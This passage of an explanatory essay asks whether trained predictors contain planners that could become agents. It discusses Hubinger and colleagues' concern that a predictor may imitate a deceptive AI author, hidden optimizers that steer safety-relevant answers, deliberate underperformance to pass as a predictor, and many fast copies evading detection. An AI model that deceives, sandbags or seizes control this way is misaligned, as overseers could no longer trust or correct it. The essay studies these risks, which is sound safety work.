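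| Maze model, reaching goal B | Yes | No | No |
| Robot, reaching a pedestrian's destination | Yes | No | No |
| Route finder on a phone, reaching the user's destination | Yes | Yes | No, though the user may |
| Robot, reaching its own destination | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third premise is true if "contains an optimizer" refers only to the first column, but the worry about unwanted objectives concerns the other two.

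In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) built a program for which the first two columns differ in an unusual way. The program makes short animations of a robot and a living cube of cheese in a kitchen. It models a viewer as an inverse planner with 30 hypotheses, each combining the tile the cheese wants to reach, the tile the robot wants to reach, if any, and how much the robot wants to help or hinder the cheese.

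It then searches for an animation that will give the viewer a chosen impression. To portray a helpful robot, it tries 500 starting positions and builds a script from each, favouring steps that make the modelled viewer more confident that the robot is helping. When Chandra and colleagues instead had a helpful robot follow its best plan, the cheese had already reached the right tile, so the robot went to its own tile, stayed there and looked indifferent. In the script the search found, the robot pushes the cheese to its tile and steps back. In one of their studies, viewers were nine times more likely to correctly identify the relationship between two characters when they watched animations made this way.

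This program contains an inverse planner, but it is a separate search that makes it an optimizer. The search selects the script based on the viewer's predicted impression, not on any of the 30 sets of goals. Anyone can make a predictor part of an optimizer in this way, by searching for the action with the most desirable predicted result.

Cohen and Hutter use a similar distinction against another of Yudkowsky's arguments, which resembles the three-premise one. Yudkowsky argues that a system able to imitate people's reasoning about means and ends must contain that kind of reasoning, and that this part of the system will discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, and will then control them. Cohen and Hutter object first that human planning is rather lazy, so a good imitation of it would be too. Their more basic objection is that a planning subroutine must be given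 a goal, a list of available actions and an account of their effects. Given the goal of manufacturing computers by typing on a keyboard, it might return a list of keystrokes that would send the right emails, but no emails are sent unless something else types those keystrokes.

They allow for one exception, a planning problem in which the available actions write values into the memory where the subroutine stores its answer. In that case, returning the plan would carry it out. They see no reason why imitating people would require giving the subroutine that problem.

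This shows that a system can compute a plan without itself carrying it out. However, people usually build imitators to use their output. If the system predicts that a person would send an email and a program then sends it, the plan is carried out, and its safety depends on whose plan it was.

### When a prediction becomes a policy

The maze model predicts the next action by averaging over the possible goals. If it assigns probability 1 to goal A, the terms for all the other goals are zero, and the prediction is exactly the policy that the planner computed for an agent with that goal.

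In the earlier worked example, an agent at a fork went left, passing up a shortcut to B. Suppose it keeps returning to the fork with the same goal and goes left every time. An agent that wants A goes left with probability 0.88, and the model's prediction approaches this figure:

| Left turns seen so far | Probability of goal A | Predicted probability of going left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
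| 1 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.88 |

Suppose an engineer connects the model to a small cart, which chooses each move at random according to the model's predicted probabilities. After five left turns, the cart moves almost exactly like an agent that wants A. If someone moves a wall, the cart will find the new route. If the engineer has it always make the most probable move, it will pursue A more reliably than the agent the model was predicting.

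The model doesn't even have to be certain of the agent's goal. Suppose it has seen nothing yet and treats the cart's own moves as evidence about the agent. The cart first goes left with probability 0.57. If it does, the model raises the probability of A to 0.77, and the cart next goes left with probability 0.74. The chance of two left turns is therefore 0.42. A machine that tossed a coin to choose A or B and then pursued that goal would also go left twice with probability 0.42. The two would also match for any longer sequence if the model assumes that the goal never changes. The cart therefore behaves as if it had picked a goal at the start and kept it, although no part of the cart makes that choice.

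The cart still differs from an agent that wants A. The cart infers its goal from evidence, so a convincing recording of the agent heading for B would redirect it, whereas an agent that wanted A would have no reason to change course. A similar test is possible in chess. If White has just given away a rook and a bishop for nothing, a system predicting White should expect more weak moves, while a system trying to win as White would play the best move it could find. The test isn't conclusive, because a system with some other goal could play badly to pass for a predictor.

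### Whose plans does it predict?

Evan Hubinger returned to the subject with different co-authors in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which considers large language models as predictors of the text that the world is likely to produce. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a pure predictor would never try to turn the world into a computer for making better predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

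Their main concern is therefore that a system may predict the wrong agent. A record of an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from people in 1990, but from a machine by 2022. Similarly, a predictor asked to continue a document containing a full solution to a very hard problem may infer that an AI wrote it, and that AI might be deceptive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior probability of a deceptive AI author is 1 in 1,000. Such an author would produce an apparently complete solution half the time, and a human author would do so 1 time in 10,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the deceptive AI wrote the solution is 83%, so a good predictor would mostly write what that AI would write. The predictor could do harm without being superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a person doing his best to imitate a malicious superintelligence shouldn't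 be trusted either.

They still consider careful use of predictors the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from such models. They suggest asking the models to predict what people would write in a world without advanced AI.

Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about imitating people. They argue that a system that gained total control over humanity would be a terrible imitation of a human, because no human has ever done so. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) disputes the idea that imitation keeps a system at a human level, because developers train systems on the writing of nearly everyone, not of one person. Such a system could plan with more knowledge than any individual has, act much faster, and perhaps make copies of itself.

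Cohen and Hutter could reply that behaviour of this kind would also be easy to distinguish from a human's. This reply works for a single spectacular act, but less well for a thousand fast copies of a competent engineer, because each copy could pass for human in every message while together they did what no human could.

### Training that ignores consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent proposal for a safe predictor. Its approach is meant to prevent the predictor's outputs from being selected to serve an objective. The paper distinguishes making honest predictions about agents from being an agent that chooses its predictions for their effects.

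Suppose a traffic service forecasts a jam on a bridge, and drivers who see the forecast stay away. If its engineers kept whichever version of the forecaster was most accurate after release, they would tend to select versions whose forecasts made themselves true. Bengio and colleagues require "consequence-invariant" training, which selects between versions using only a fixed set of data. The forecaster can still predict how drivers will react to a forecast, but training never rewards it for causing the reaction.

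The proposal also records most statements in the training data as "this author claimed X", so the system has to explain why people express goals and has less reason to adopt those goals itself. Separate code, which developers can inspect, makes any decisions. This code uses the predictor to estimate the risk of harm before releasing an answer.

Bengio and colleagues then derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

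P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many mistaken safety judgements that supported one another, and that C is small because nothing in the training favours such mistakes.

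A planner inside the predictor weakens the first of these arguments. In the maze planner, changing the cost of a diagonal step alters every prediction that involves one. A single change could likewise produce many mistakes that look coordinated, so such mistakes may be less rare than if each had to arise separately. Bengio and colleagues can still answer that training doesn't directly push towards such a change. They acknowledge a remaining concern that an optimizer hidden in the network could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Their guarantee also doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor.

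Cohen and Hutter think training would gradually remove a hidden optimizer. Its only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part of the network did the imitating. They consider that job trivial, so they expect training to replace the optimizer with something simpler or put its parameters to better use.

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues raised a problem that neither reply fully answers. The maze planner searches through routes, but a more powerful predictor might search for a program that solves part of its task, and the program it finds and runs might have harmful aims of its own. Unlike an agent with good aims, a pure predictor would have no reason to avoid this. They suggest relying more on reasoning in explicit steps, so that no single pass through the network has to be powerful enough for such a search.

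### A planner learned by predicting others

A system trained only to predict makes no decisions, so it has no planner of its own to reuse. Any planner it contains is part of its knowledge of how agents behave, which is how a theory theorist would describe the onlooker's planner. Similarly, a police officer can know how burglars choose houses, and even work out exactly which house they will choose next, without being a burglar.

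But she could use that knowledge to commit a burglary, and a trained system could make a similar change. Hubinger and colleagues expect language models to acquire the machinery for long-term planning because they have to predict people, who plan for the long term. Further training could then lead the system to use this machinery to choose its own outputs. Developers commonly follow the prediction stage with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes answers that people rate highly more likely. At first, the model might predict what a very helpful agent would write. Training might then discard most of the model's representation of that agent and keep only "its core optimization process".

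Simulation theorists hold that people use their planner first to make their own decisions and later to predict other people's. Here the order is reversed. Liu and colleagues suggested something similar about infants, whose understanding of other people may help them learn to plan.

Developers often limit this change with a KL penalty, which grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from those of the original predictor. In the ideal case, the resulting policy is

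new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the predictor expects an agent to go left with probability 0.74 and right with probability 0.26, and developers give a reward of 1 for going right. If λ is 1, the new policy goes right with probability 0.49. If λ is 0.1, it goes right more than 99.9% of the time.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the predictor as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the result might still be a predictor that has in effect learned to predict an agent who goes right, though it might instead be an agent that seeks the reward. They consider the first possibility plausible but uncertain, and suggest mixing ordinary prediction into the later training so that the model can't lose the rest of what it has learned.

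The question applies to the leading language models. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe all of them as reinforcement learners kept close to a purely predictive policy by this penalty. They also argue that the penalty is an unreliable safeguard when that policy is a Bayesian predictor. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance about imitation doesn't extend to such systems, because it depends on training that rewards only a good match with what people do.

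A system trained both to act and to predict other agents might use one planner or two. This is an empirical question, and it is easier to investigate in a network than in a brain. Researchers could train a network to steer through mazes and to predict other agents in them, then disable the parts it uses to find its own routes and see whether its predictions fail in the same mazes.

A network with a single planner would need a signal to mark whose goal it was planning for, like the block on motor commands in the model by Oztop and colleagues. If that signal failed, the network could act on a goal it had only attributed to someone else.
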